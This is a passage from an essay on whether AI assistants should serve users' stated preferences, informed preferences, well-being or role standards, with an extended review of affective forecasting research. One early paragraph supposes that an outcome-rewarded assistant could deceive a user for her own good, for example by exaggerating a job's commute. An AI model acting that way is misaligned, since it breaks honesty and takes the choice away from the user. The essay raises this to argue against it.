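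John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may seize them, since they do not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, Mill thought an adult in a normal state of mind should be warned and then left free to cross. Mira's case calls for a warning because she has time to listen, the jobs differ by one point, and she can resign.

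The warning also has to be honest. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that a system trained on outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. Overstating confidence in a treatment makes patients more likely to stick to it, and leaving out the right fact can stop someone from pursuing a doomed business plan. An assistant rewarded for Mira's lived happiness could likewise earn more reward by exaggerating the commute to job A. Kazeev and Phan call this the mirror image of flattery, which deceives people to win their approval rather than to improve their lives. Their solution is to make honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh. The system may still choose what to emphasize and when to raise it, as an honest doctor does.

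People can still ask for stronger guidance. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from a system that sets those goals for them. Some people may want an assistant that only follows instructions, and others may choose one that promotes their long-term development. Mira could tell her assistant in January to argue with her whenever she seems to be chasing status. If she takes a different view in June, her January request is at least something she actually said, unlike a prediction of what she would say. Having both requests on record does not settle which should count, but a standing rule that she may withdraw the January request at any time would settle it.

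### Standards for the role of assistant

The rules so far, such as "warn but do not overrule" and "never deceive someone for their own good", describe how a good assistant behaves towards anyone, not what Mira prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI should be aligned to standards of this kind instead of to preferences.

Their case starts from the claim that people construct preferences from values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing, and may find some options impossible to compare. This matters little in a narrow setting. Someone buying groceries can usually say how to weigh quality against cost, so a system can learn a score that combines them. But a system that advises someone over many years faces conflicts between values that the person has never weighed against each other.

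Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution. They work when people's wants change because they have learned something, as when Mira hears how job A feels, but not when the change leaves people neither better nor worse informed, as when they drift, adopt a new way of life or adapt to an oppressive environment. A system that served only a person's current preferences would have a reason to shift them towards ones that are easier to satisfy. To rule this out, the system would again have to know which changes of mind are legitimate.

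They also argue that developers already train assistants on role standards without describing it that way. Raters usually answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions or whether it is truthful and harmless. A teacher marking an essay makes the same kind of judgment, since she can call it good without wanting to read it. On this view, the ratings are evidence about what makes a good answer, and the rater has no hidden "true reward function" for the system to recover.

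According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant would not be overconfident about what a person wants, or assume that their preferences in one setting carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it would help the person make the most informed choice they can, without pretending to know which option is best. It would respect the values behind a request, which can take priority over the request itself, and let those values develop without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, so it might dissuade a user who wished someone harm in anger, and might refuse to help.

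The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but it uses this knowledge to do its job and does not treat it as a quantity to maximize. The people the assistant affects should negotiate what its job requires. Under extrapolated volition, one AI would act on what humanity as a whole would want, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many systems, each with norms that people have agreed on for it.

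*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The review started from four influential papers and followed citations from 2016 to 2024. All four concern training on human feedback or closely related methods, so the sample probably overstates how much the field as a whole relies on preferences. But these methods also shaped the assistants people use.

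*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes replacing bare preferences with what it calls thick models of value, which record why people want things. A preference ordering can show that someone puts career before relationships, but it looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. It also cannot represent that a person values honesty because it makes trust possible. A thick model would represent such reasons and distinguish values from addictions and passing fads. An assistant using one might work out that a user who asks about health means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. *Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges that these models are still mostly theoretical. It also cautions against merely writing values down in ordinary language, since vague principles fail in new situations and people can then use slogans to co-opt them.

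Proposals to aim at flourishing add another kind of content. *Positive Alignment* draws on research that counts health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of a good life. A system could use such a list to notice that job A would leave Mira no time for her friends, which may not be clear from a happiness score or her stated wish. The proposal would let users and communities decide what flourishing means for them, so the list would give the system factors to consider without determining which choice is best.

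Kazeev and Phan trust public agreement less. They object that people with harmful values could negotiate a standard that endorses those values. They would instead require systems to pursue competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, a floor that no user or culture could lower. Above that floor, systems could adapt to local conventions and to reasonable disagreements about what matters. Whether an answer is competent depends on the user's goal. If Mira wants to be happy, a competent assistant gives her accurate advice about happiness, even if she dislikes hearing it.

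### Does informed preference come back?

Each of these proposals rejects preference as the target but still appeals to what people would want on reflection. Kazeev and Phan defend their floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would like to deal with. *Full-Stack Alignment* criticizes the idea of full information for depending on outside judgments, but it separates real changes in values from drift by asking whether a person would endorse the change after further deliberation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to help people make informed choices. They also consider a case where a majority would enjoy AI-generated copies of copyrighted stories, and suggest that one might defend a veto for the copyright holders as a policy everyone would prefer once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

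Informed preference is therefore relevant again, but to a different question. Mira and other users now have to say how they want an assistant to treat them when they are about to make a mistake. Mira no longer has to say which of two lives she would want if she knew what both were like. The new question doesn't require an advisor with the memories of many lifetimes, because most adults have had both candid and flattering friends, and have given and received unwanted advice. They can also try a standard for a year and then revise it.

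People may also miswant an assistant. Kazeev and Phan note that users say they value honesty but reward agreement when they rate answers. These users may mispredict how candour will feel, or they may predict it correctly and value candour anyway, as people value a demanding coach. A public standard is somewhat protected from the temptation of flattery, because people negotiate it at a time when they aren't being flattered, but it is less protected from shared mistakes. If nearly everyone overestimates how much bad news will hurt, they may agree on an assistant that is gentler than they would like in practice.

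A role standard can require the assistant to give Mira the figures for both jobs and respect her decision, but it does not settle whether a point of happiness is worth more than better work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would see this as an advantage, since they think the assistant should stay agnostic about such choices. Anyone who hoped an AI would identify the better life will be disappointed. A powerful system that acts on its own for long periods also cannot always ask its user, so its standard would have to cover how to act when nobody has decided.

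### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Two leading developers have published their own role standards. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

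OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, even where some people would dislike the result, rather than pursue well-being as their overall goal. The chain ranks the Spec itself and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. In a March 2026 text on its approach to the Spec, OpenAI described benefiting humanity as the company's goal and not one for models to pursue on their own. It argued that if models obeyed only the instructions that fitted its view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone.

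The October revision deals directly with informed preference. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, and also one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, it can point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email. But, as in the argument about hypothetical consent, it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

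Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives well-being a more direct role. Claude should consider a person's final goals and unstated standards as well as their request, and should give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. People may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply provide it unless they have said they want to improve their skills. The constitution also treats paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. If a legal activity endangers only the person who asks for help with it, Claude should generally lean towards that person's autonomy.

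Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and regrets that OpenAI removed passages asking its models to love humanity and be curious. Under either document, an assistant could probably question Mira's choice of job A before writing her acceptance letter. The documents could differ in how readily it would do this when she has asked only for a letter, because Anthropic asks Claude to attend to her long-term flourishing, while OpenAI starts from her intent.

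Both companies describe how they want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully meet the revised Spec and that it was exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec give little guidance for difficult cases, because several considerations support the same answer. The angry email seems open to this complaint, because most people have regretted sending one, a pause is almost no trouble, and the user can still press send. With Mira's jobs, by contrast, the assistant would be raising a doubt about a decision she may have thought about for months, based on a one-point difference in other people's reports.

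## How badly people mispredict their feelings

An assistant has more reason to question Mira's choice of job A if forecasts like hers usually go wrong. Psychologists have tested such forecasts since the 1990s, but they disagree about how large the errors are and when people make them. Mira's case also depends on how often people rank their options in the wrong order, which few of the studies measured.

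### Forecasts and reports

In a typical study, people forecast how they will feel some time after an event, then report how they feel when that time comes. If someone forecasts 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 and later reports 60, they have overestimated by 20 points. Some researchers follow the same people throughout, while others compare one group's forecasts with reports from another group that has already been through the event.

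*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) used the second method to study tenure at the University of Texas. On a scale from 1 to 7, 33 assistant professors forecast an average happiness of 5.90 over the first five years after getting tenure and 3.42 after failing to get it. Former assistant professors who had got tenure in the previous five years reported an average of 5.24, and those who had failed to get it reported 4.71. The forecasters expected a gap of about 2.5 points, but the reported gap was about 0.5.

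Only seven people had recently failed to get tenure, so the difference in reported happiness between them and those who had recently succeeded is very uncertain, and Gilbert and colleagues advise caution about it. The professors who failed may also have cared less about tenure to begin with. To avoid this second problem, the researchers followed the same voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas. A month after the election, they reached 25 of the original 57. Supporters of the losing candidate had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but they reported 5.33.

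People were better at forecasting the effects of good outcomes. Students without a partner expected to be at 5.79 six months into a relationship, and students who had recently started one reported 5.91. But students who had never been through a breakup expected to be at 3.89 two months after one, while those who had recently been through one reported 5.42.

*Affective forecasting* (2022), by the Happier Lives Institute, summarizes several other well-known studies, which compare groups living in different circumstances. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) found that people in California and the American Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, although both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. Riis and colleagues (2005) found that kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people were in similar moods, although the healthy people expected to feel far worse on dialysis. Walsh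 and Ayton (2009) found a similar pattern for chronic conditions such as diabetes and asthma.

| Comparison | Scale | Expected gap | Lived gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting tenure or failing to, first five years | 1 to 7 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Living in California or the Midwest | −5 to +5 | 0.6 | About 0 |
| Being healthy or on dialysis, as healthy people forecast it | −2 to +2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Being healthy or on dialysis, as patients forecast it | −2 to +2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
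| Being healthy or chronically ill, as healthy people forecast it | 1 to 9 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The dialysis patients overestimated the gap too, even though they had presumably once lived without dialysis. So people can mispredict how an experience would feel despite having had it before.

People exaggerated a difference in all these cases, but the averages give little sign that they preferred the worse option. The professors who got tenure were, if anything, slightly happier than those who did not. The exaggeration can still mislead someone who has to give something up for the option they prefer. A Midwesterner who leaves close friends behind for an expected gain of 0.6 points may get almost nothing in return.

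### Why forecasts miss

One cause is focalism, the tendency to think only about the event and forget what else will be going on. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of football fans who, when imagining how they will feel after a big win, neglect the work deadlines, car repairs and visits from friends that will also affect their mood. Californians and Midwesterners seem to have made this mistake about the weather. Californians were indeed more satisfied with their weather, but weather is a small part of life.

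Another cause is immune neglect. Gilbert and colleagues use "psychological immune system" for the ways people make bad news easier to live with, such as finding excuses, playing down what they lost or deciding that they never wanted it. These work best when people do not notice they are using them, so people leave them out of their forecasts. The Texan voters who had opposed George W. Bush provide some evidence. They rated him more highly a month after he won, before he had taken office, though they had not expected to change their minds.

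Gilbert and colleagues tested this idea in the laboratory by giving students unflattering feedback about their personalities. The researchers told some students that the feedback came from a computer program, which made it easy to dismiss, and told others that it came from a team of skilled clinicians. Across this and two similar experiments, people predicting their feelings expected to feel equally bad for equally long whether or not the bad news was easy to explain away. They therefore misjudged some situations more than others, and such uneven errors can change which option looks best.

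People also project their present tastes and moods onto the future. Unlike the other two causes, this can easily lead to underestimates of future feelings. Someone who shops for food right after a large meal may underestimate how much they will want to eat later. If Mira is lonely when she compares the jobs, she may give too much weight to one job's friendly colleagues, even though she might have plenty of company a year from now.

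Gilbert and colleagues also attribute these errors to false theories that people absorb from their culture, such as the belief that getting rich brings lasting happiness. They add that people may exaggerate a forecast because it is useful at the time, as when a student imagines that failing algebra would ruin her life and so goes to the library to study. Her forecast might be more accurate if she had to base a decision on it.

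### The dispute over the question

In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that much of the impact bias comes from how researchers word their questions. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, explain the problem. A researcher asks a professor to imagine failing to get tenure and to predict how happy they will feel in general a year later. When the time comes, the researcher asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning tenure. Most participants took the first question to mean how they would feel when thinking about the event. Their forecasts looked too extreme because they were compared with answers to a different question.

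Levine's team found that forecasts were far more accurate when both the forecast and the later report were about people's feelings toward the event itself. They also combined the results of earlier studies and found that people reliably overestimated their feelings only when researchers waited before asking for the report and then asked how they felt in general.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). In 1998, Gilbert and colleagues had already answered a similar objection. They accepted that forecasters have the event in mind and that people living through its aftermath often do not, but they counted this as a real forecasting error, as when someone predicts a year of misery because they forget that they will have other things to think about. In their laboratory studies, they also asked students how they felt only minutes after the bad news, when the students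 would still remember it clearly.

Both sides have a point, and which one applies to Mira depends on how she reached her forecast of 8. She made the mistake Gilbert and colleagues describe, and it affected a real decision, if she pictured how proud she would feel whenever she thought about having job A and took that for her average mood. But if people confuse how they feel when thinking about an event with their average mood only when they read a questionnaire, the studies exaggerate how much people miswant.

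Lench and colleagues then measured different aspects of feeling separately. They asked 643 students to forecast how they would feel two days after getting an exam grade, and 706 people to forecast how they would feel after Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election, both that week and three weeks later. The table shows the average overestimate.

| What people forecast | Exam grade | Election |
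|---|---|---|
| How strongly they would feel about it | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| How often they would feel that way | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| How it would affect their overall mood | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| How they would feel in general (the disputed question) | 2.02 | 1.62 |

The scales ran from 1 to 9, except that people rated frequency and mood after the election in steps of 10% of the day. They overestimated by about 14 percentage points how much of the day they would have feelings about the result. For overall mood, the overestimate grew from about 8 points in the week of the election to 18 points three weeks later, which fits the idea that people underrate how well they will adapt. The contrast is weaker in the exam results, where students predicted how the grade would affect their mood only slightly less accurately than how strongly they would feel about it.

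The disputed question produced the largest errors in both studies, as Levine's team would expect. But people also overestimated frequency and mood when the questions matched, so wording cannot explain the whole bias. In further experiments, Lench and colleagues found that people misjudged how often they would have a feeling because they misjudged how often they would think about the event. This supports focalism as an explanation for that kind of error, but not for all of them.

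People are best at forecasting how strong a feeling will be when they have it. This is discouraging if we measure happiness by adding up moments, as Kahneman and colleagues do, because a life's total also depends on how often people have the feeling and how long it lasts. Mira could be right about how proud job A would make her feel and still overestimate how happy she would be on an average day, because she would spend most of it thinking about something else.

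### When people expect too little

People can also underestimate their feelings. For example, they enjoy talking to strangers and are hurt by social exclusion more than they expect. Lench and colleagues mention sensory details that are hard to imagine in advance, such as the smell of baking cookies. Focalism can make people exaggerate an event's importance, but they can also fail to imagine what will make it moving or enjoyable.

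*Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) lists results from a selection of recent studies. For positive feelings, its table has six overestimates and six underestimates. For negative feelings, it has sixteen overestimates and two underestimates. These counts don't show how large the errors were, but they fit the Texas studies, in which people mostly erred by expecting to feel worse than they did.

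An assistant therefore should not discount every hopeful forecast. Mira may be overrating job A, but she may equally be underrating how much she would enjoy the ordinary conversations at job B. If she is avoiding an option because she dreads it, there is better evidence that she is exaggerating how bad it would be.

### Better and worse days

*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts about ordinary days rather than rare events such as tenure decisions and presidential elections. It analyses responses from 209 people in Australia, who forecast their feelings for the coming week before it began and for the next day each evening. Over the seven days, a phone app asked them up to nine times a day how they felt at that moment. They also rated their feelings for the whole day each evening and for the whole week at the end. All ratings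 were on a scale from 0 to 100, with positive feelings (such as relaxed or excited) rated separately from negative ones (such as sad or anxious).

| Forecast | Against reports in the moment | Against ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings tomorrow | 3.3 too high | 2.1 too high |
| Negative feelings tomorrow | 5.7 too high | No clear difference |
| Positive feelings next week | 3.3 too high | No clear difference |
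| Negative feelings next week | 16.0 too high | 8.1 too high |

Most of these errors are small. The exception is negative feeling over the coming week, which people forecast at about 40, while their reports in the moment averaged about 24. Forecasts were mostly closer to people's later ratings of how they had felt than to their reports in the moment. Moeck and colleagues suggest this is because forecasts and later ratings both draw on memory. A researcher who checks forecasts only against later ratings may therefore miss part of the error.

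The table shows absolute accuracy, or whether people get the level of a feeling right. Relative accuracy is whether higher forecasts go with stronger feelings. Someone might usually rate their positive feelings at 50, forecast 80 for tomorrow and then report 60. Their forecast was 20 points off in absolute terms, but they correctly predicted a better day than usual.

Participants in the Australian study showed some relative accuracy. When a person forecast positive feelings 10 points above their own average, their reports the next day were about 2.6 points above average. For negative feelings, the figure was 2.5 points. These slopes of about 0.25 show that people can tell better days from worse ones, but not very reliably. When forecasts were compared with the evening ratings, the slope for positive feelings was slightly higher, at 0.31, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3.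 With a correlation of that size and bell-shaped distributions, a person who chose between two days by picking the one with the higher forecast would pick the better day about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That may reflect unforeseeable events, such as a quarrel or a bad night's sleep, and considerable noise in mood ratings rather than a failure of self-knowledge. People did better when they knew what they were forecasting. Each morning for two weeks, 69 people in a second study named the event they were least looking forward to that day, forecast how it would make them feel, and rated their actual feelings about it that evening. The slopes were 0.61 for positive feelings and 0.48 for negative ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, people overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15. However, the evening survey first asked whether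 the event had gone as expected, which may have influenced the ratings.

Mathieu and Gosling (2012) had already distinguished absolute from relative accuracy in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found that people tend to be inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. This relative accuracy may not help Mira choose between two jobs, because much of the research collects one forecast per person and event, and a correlation then compares people with each other. It may show, for example, that professors who expect to take failure harder than their colleagues really do. Mira could be wrong about which job she would enjoy more even if she correctly expects to enjoy job A more than most people would.

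In the Australian results, the slope was about 0.8 between people but about 0.25 between one person's days. People who generally forecast more positive days did have them, so they seem to know their own temperaments better than they know how tomorrow will go. Slopes within a person are closer to what Mira needs, but her jobs differ in more lasting ways than two days of the same week, so they may be easier to tell apart.

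### Errors that change the choice

A forecast can be far too high and still lead to the right choice. Suppose that a person's forecast F for option i depends on the lived happiness L that it would bring:

F(i) = a + b · L(i) + e(i)

Here a is an error that applies equally to every option, b stretches or shrinks the differences between options, and e(i) is an error peculiar to option i. When the person compares A with B, the shared error a cancels out:

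F(A) − F(B) = b · [L(A) − L(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

As long as b is positive, stretching alone cannot change the order either. Someone who follows their forecasts will choose the less happy option only if the difference between the two peculiar errors outweighs the stretched difference in lived happiness. Mira's lived happiness would average 6 in job A and 7 in job B, and the table shows how three kinds of error would affect her choice.

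| Error | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs 2 points too high | 8 | 9 | B, the happier job |
| Distance from the neutral point of 5 doubled | 7 | 9 | B, the happier job |
| A 2 points too high, B 1 point too low | 8 | 6 | A, the less happy job |

Only the last row describes Mira's actual situation. In the first two, her predictions are far off in absolute terms but don't lead her to want the wrong job. So we can't learn how often people choose badly from a study that reports only how far they overestimate their feelings.

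Stretching can, however, lead to the wrong choice when a drawback isn't stretched too. Suppose job B would require a longer commute, which Mira correctly expects to lower her happiness by 1.5 points. With the forecasts in the second row, she thinks B is 2 points better before counting the commute, and so half a point better overall. In fact B is only 1 point better before counting the commute, and half a point worse overall. The impact bias can lead to this kind of mistake because people exaggerate the effect of the event they are thinking about but may not exaggerate the effect of everything they would give up for it.

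Buying a home could be such a case. In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2020) compared home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with the satisfaction they later reported. Buyers were more satisfied after moving into their own home, but they had overestimated the long-term gain. Since there was a gain, the result does not show that they should have kept renting, but it does suggest that some may have accepted too much debt or too long a commute to own a home. Life satisfaction is partly a judgment about one's life, so these were not purely forecasts of feeling.

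Several findings suggest that forecasting errors do differ between the options people compare. Before a university assigned its students to dormitories, Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) asked them how happy they would be in each. The students based their forecasts more on the buildings, which differed a lot, than on social life, which differed less, although when asked directly they said social life mattered more. The Happier Lives Institute calls this an isolation effect. Comparing options can draw attention to whatever differs most visibly, so people can overestimate how happy they would be in a handsome building and underestimate how happy they would be in a plain one with good neighbours. Mira could make the same mistake when comparing two offices.

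People also adapt to some conditions more than others. In a study by Greene, Sturm and Evelo (2016), people generally expected depression to be easier to adapt to than paralysis of the legs. The evidence suggests the opposite, probably because depression keeps occupying a person's attention while a disability need not. Someone choosing which of the two risks to reduce could therefore rank them wrongly, even if they accurately predicted how they would feel in the first week of each condition.

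More surprisingly, Smith and colleagues (2009) found that patients with a reversible ostomy were less satisfied with their lives than patients with a permanent one. An ostomy diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. One explanation is that people adapt better when they can't hope for a change. But this does not show that patients should choose a permanent ostomy. The groups may have differed in other ways, and a few unhappy months may be worth it to someone whose ostomy is then reversed.

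Overestimating how bad a loss will feel can also change a choice. Most people refuse a bet on a coin toss unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose. *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) found that people overestimate how much they will dwell on a loss and underestimate how readily they will explain it away. Suppose someone correctly expects to feel 4 points better if they win a coin toss, but expects to feel 6 points worse if they lose, when they would actually feel only 3 points worse. They will expect an average change of −1 and refuse the bet, although accepting would bring an average change of +0.5.

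Forecasting errors can lead people to rank options wrongly even when the errors average out to zero. In the election study, people's forecasts of how strongly they would feel were almost exactly right on average, but individual errors had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Suppose that errors about two jobs are independent and bell-shaped, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one job would make a person one point happier, their forecasts will favour the wrong job about 36% of the time. If the true difference is 4 points, this falls to about 8%. These figures are rough, because part of the spread comes from how people fill in questionnaires, and someone who overrates one job may well overrate the other. Still, people probably misrank close options often and very unequal ones rarely. Mira could easily misjudge a one-point difference, though she would also lose the least happiness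 from a mistake that small.

### Predictions about using AI

People also mispredict how they will use AI systems. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared predicted and actual chatbot use among 2,691 people, on simple tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted they would use a chatbot for 33% of the tasks. Another group, who did the tasks with the option of using one, used it for 47%. People expected the chatbot to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier tasks, it made them about 10 seconds slower, largely because writing the prompt took so long.

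Most of these predictions are about behaviour and time, not feeling. The closest to an affective forecast is the prediction about mental effort, which people rated from 1 to 7. They expected the chatbot to reduce it by 0.90 points, but the actual reduction was 0.62. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the results show the average error but not how wrong any individual was.

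On the easier tasks, people expected the chatbot to be faster when it was slower, so their error about time does reverse the order of the options. Practice did not correct this error. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without the chatbot. Those who had used it chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to believe that it saved time. Someone who wants the chatbot only to save time is mistaken about how to do so, but someone who simply likes using it need not be making a mistake.

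People can also be wrong about why they want help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. Across 750 choices, people tended to pick the email that would take more effort to write (a correlation of 0.60), while urgency made no overall difference. Yet when asked what had mattered most, they ranked urgency first, slightly ahead of effort. A rule based on these rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted every factor equally and 61.3% for one based on the choices themselves.

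These people were wrong about why they wanted something, which is different from being wrong about how much they would like it. Someone may wrongly believe that they want help with an email because it is urgent, and still be as pleased with the draft as they expected. Correcting their explanation would give them no reason to turn down the help.

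## Whether choosing against one's happiness is a mistake

Mira might choose job A because she wrongly expects to be happier there, or she might choose it knowing that she would be happier in job B. Only the first choice is miswanting. A system that aimed at lived happiness would treat both choices as mistakes, while one that aimed at informed preferences would correct only the first.

Gilbert and Wilson define wanting as a prediction of liking. If every want worked this way, nobody could knowingly want an option they expected to make them less happy. But if people often want such options, a gap between what they choose and what makes them happy doesn't by itself show that they predicted badly.

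### Sleep or $60,000

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people to imagine choices such as one between two jobs. The participants included patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults and students at Cornell University. One job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other pays $140,000 but leaves time for only 6. Participants said which option they thought would make them happier and which they would choose.

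The study compares people's choices with their own forecasts, so a wrong forecast can't explain why the two differ. Someone who expects to be happier with more sleep but still takes the money is choosing against their forecast, whether or not it is accurate.

Across 13 scenarios, the two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. The table shows how often Cornell students gave different answers in six of the scenarios, excluding students who expected to be equally happy either way.

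| First option or second option | Expected to be happier with the first, chose the second | Expected to be happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| A more sociable college or a more selective one | 22% | 3% |
| Leaving a legacy or more income | 17% | 8% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 12% | 5% |
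| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

Most of the disagreements between what people chose and what they predicted would make them happier run in the same direction. In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured the money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness. If the disagreements were careless slips, they should run about equally in both directions, as they do for fruit.

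The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Of these, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status best explained their choices once the researchers had controlled for expected happiness. Live Science's *Most Choose Cash Over Happiness, Study Shows* quotes Rees-Jones, one of the researchers, as saying that some participants expected to be happier with one option but thought their families would be happier if they took the better-paid one. Still, a student's own expected happiness predicted choices far better than any other aspect, and better than all 11 combined.

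When the researchers asked the students about any such discrepancies, only 7% called them a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret them. People may be reluctant to admit a mistake, so the 7% is weak evidence. Poor self-control could also be involved, since in 28% of cases people said they would choose one option but would want themselves to choose the other. But the other aspects still helped to explain choices when the researchers left these cases out.

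The share of people who give up happiness also depends on how much they get in return. Some of the Denver patients chose between a legacy and an income three times, with a different income each time. At any one income, about 12% chose against their expected happiness, but 22% did so at least once. Someone who always picks the happier option in a survey may not have been offered enough to give it up.

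### Choosing a hospital

People might choose differently when the choice is real. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same three co-authors surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked hospital training programmes. The students had deliberated for months, and a matching system that rewards honest rankings would use their lists to assign them to programmes. They rated each of their top four programmes on how happy they expected to be there on a typical day, and on features such as prestige, social life and stress.

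The researchers compared these programmes in pairs. In 52% of comparisons, students expected to be happier in the programme they had ranked higher, in 27% they expected to be equally happy, and in 21% they expected to be less happy. If two programmes differed only by 20 points out of 100 in prestige, a student would choose the more prestigious one about 62% of the time, but would be no more likely to expect to be happier there. Career prospects and a partner's wishes also counted for more in students' choices than in their forecasts of their happiness, while social life counted for less.

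An unpleasant residency might lead to a happier career, so a student who accepts one may still be trying to maximize lifetime happiness. The researchers therefore also asked students to predict their happiness in the first ten years after training, in the rest of their career and in retirement. They combined all the forecasts into one score, weighting them to match the students' choices as closely as possible. This score was still higher for the lower-ranked programme in 28% of comparisons.

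The students made their forecasts after submitting their rankings, so they may have talked themselves into expecting more happiness from their first choice. If so, the true gap is larger than the measured one. But only about 18% of the students contacted completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

### When people know how happy each life is

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, point out a weakness in the 83% figure. People may expect that getting what they want will make them happy, so their choices can match their forecasts of happiness even if happiness isn't their goal. People would probably predict that they would smile more in the life they prefer, but that wouldn't mean smiling is their main goal.

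Adler and colleagues therefore included happiness in the description of each life and asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between two lives at a time. In one pair, Michael is healthy but grumpy and often anxious, and rates his happiness at 4 out of 10. Justin has a chronic disease that causes him moderate pain several times a day, but he is cheerful and rates his happiness at 8. Other pairs set happiness, life satisfaction or a sense that life is worthwhile against income, family, career success or education.

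About 60% of answers favoured the happier or more satisfied life when the descriptions were brief, and about two-thirds did when the descriptions were as detailed as Michael's and Justin's. Health was the main exception. In the brief British version, only 31% chose to be satisfied with life but unhealthy, while 77% chose to be satisfied without career success. Each person chose between five pairs of lives, and in every version of the survey a large majority picked the less happy or less satisfied life at least once.

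The researchers also asked which life was better, rather than which one people would choose for themselves, and the answers were nearly the same. So most people who chose the less happy life probably weren't giving in to a temptation they disapproved of.

The result for career success differs from that of the Cornell study, where many students chose a practical career over a passion that they expected to make them happier. The two studies asked different groups different questions, but Adler's respondents also saw a large, explicit loss of happiness, while the Cornell students had to imagine the loss. Some of those students might have chosen their passion if they had known how much happiness they would lose by choosing the practical career.

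Respondents may not have fully accepted the descriptions. Someone who picks Michael may suspect that good health will cheer him up eventually. Usually fewer than one in five people in a separate group thought such a life unlikely, which makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

People's own circumstances also influenced their answers. When the lives differed in income, richer people were less likely to choose the happier one. LSE's *Would you choose to be happy* speculates that people who get rich without becoming as happy as they had hoped may find it easier to pretend that happiness doesn't matter than to question their goal. But they may also have become rich because they cared more about money to begin with. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of 4,000 people, found that happier people were more likely to choose happy lives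 and healthier people healthy ones. Perhaps people better understand what they have, or just don't want to lose it.

### Ski trips, points and a chocolate cockroach

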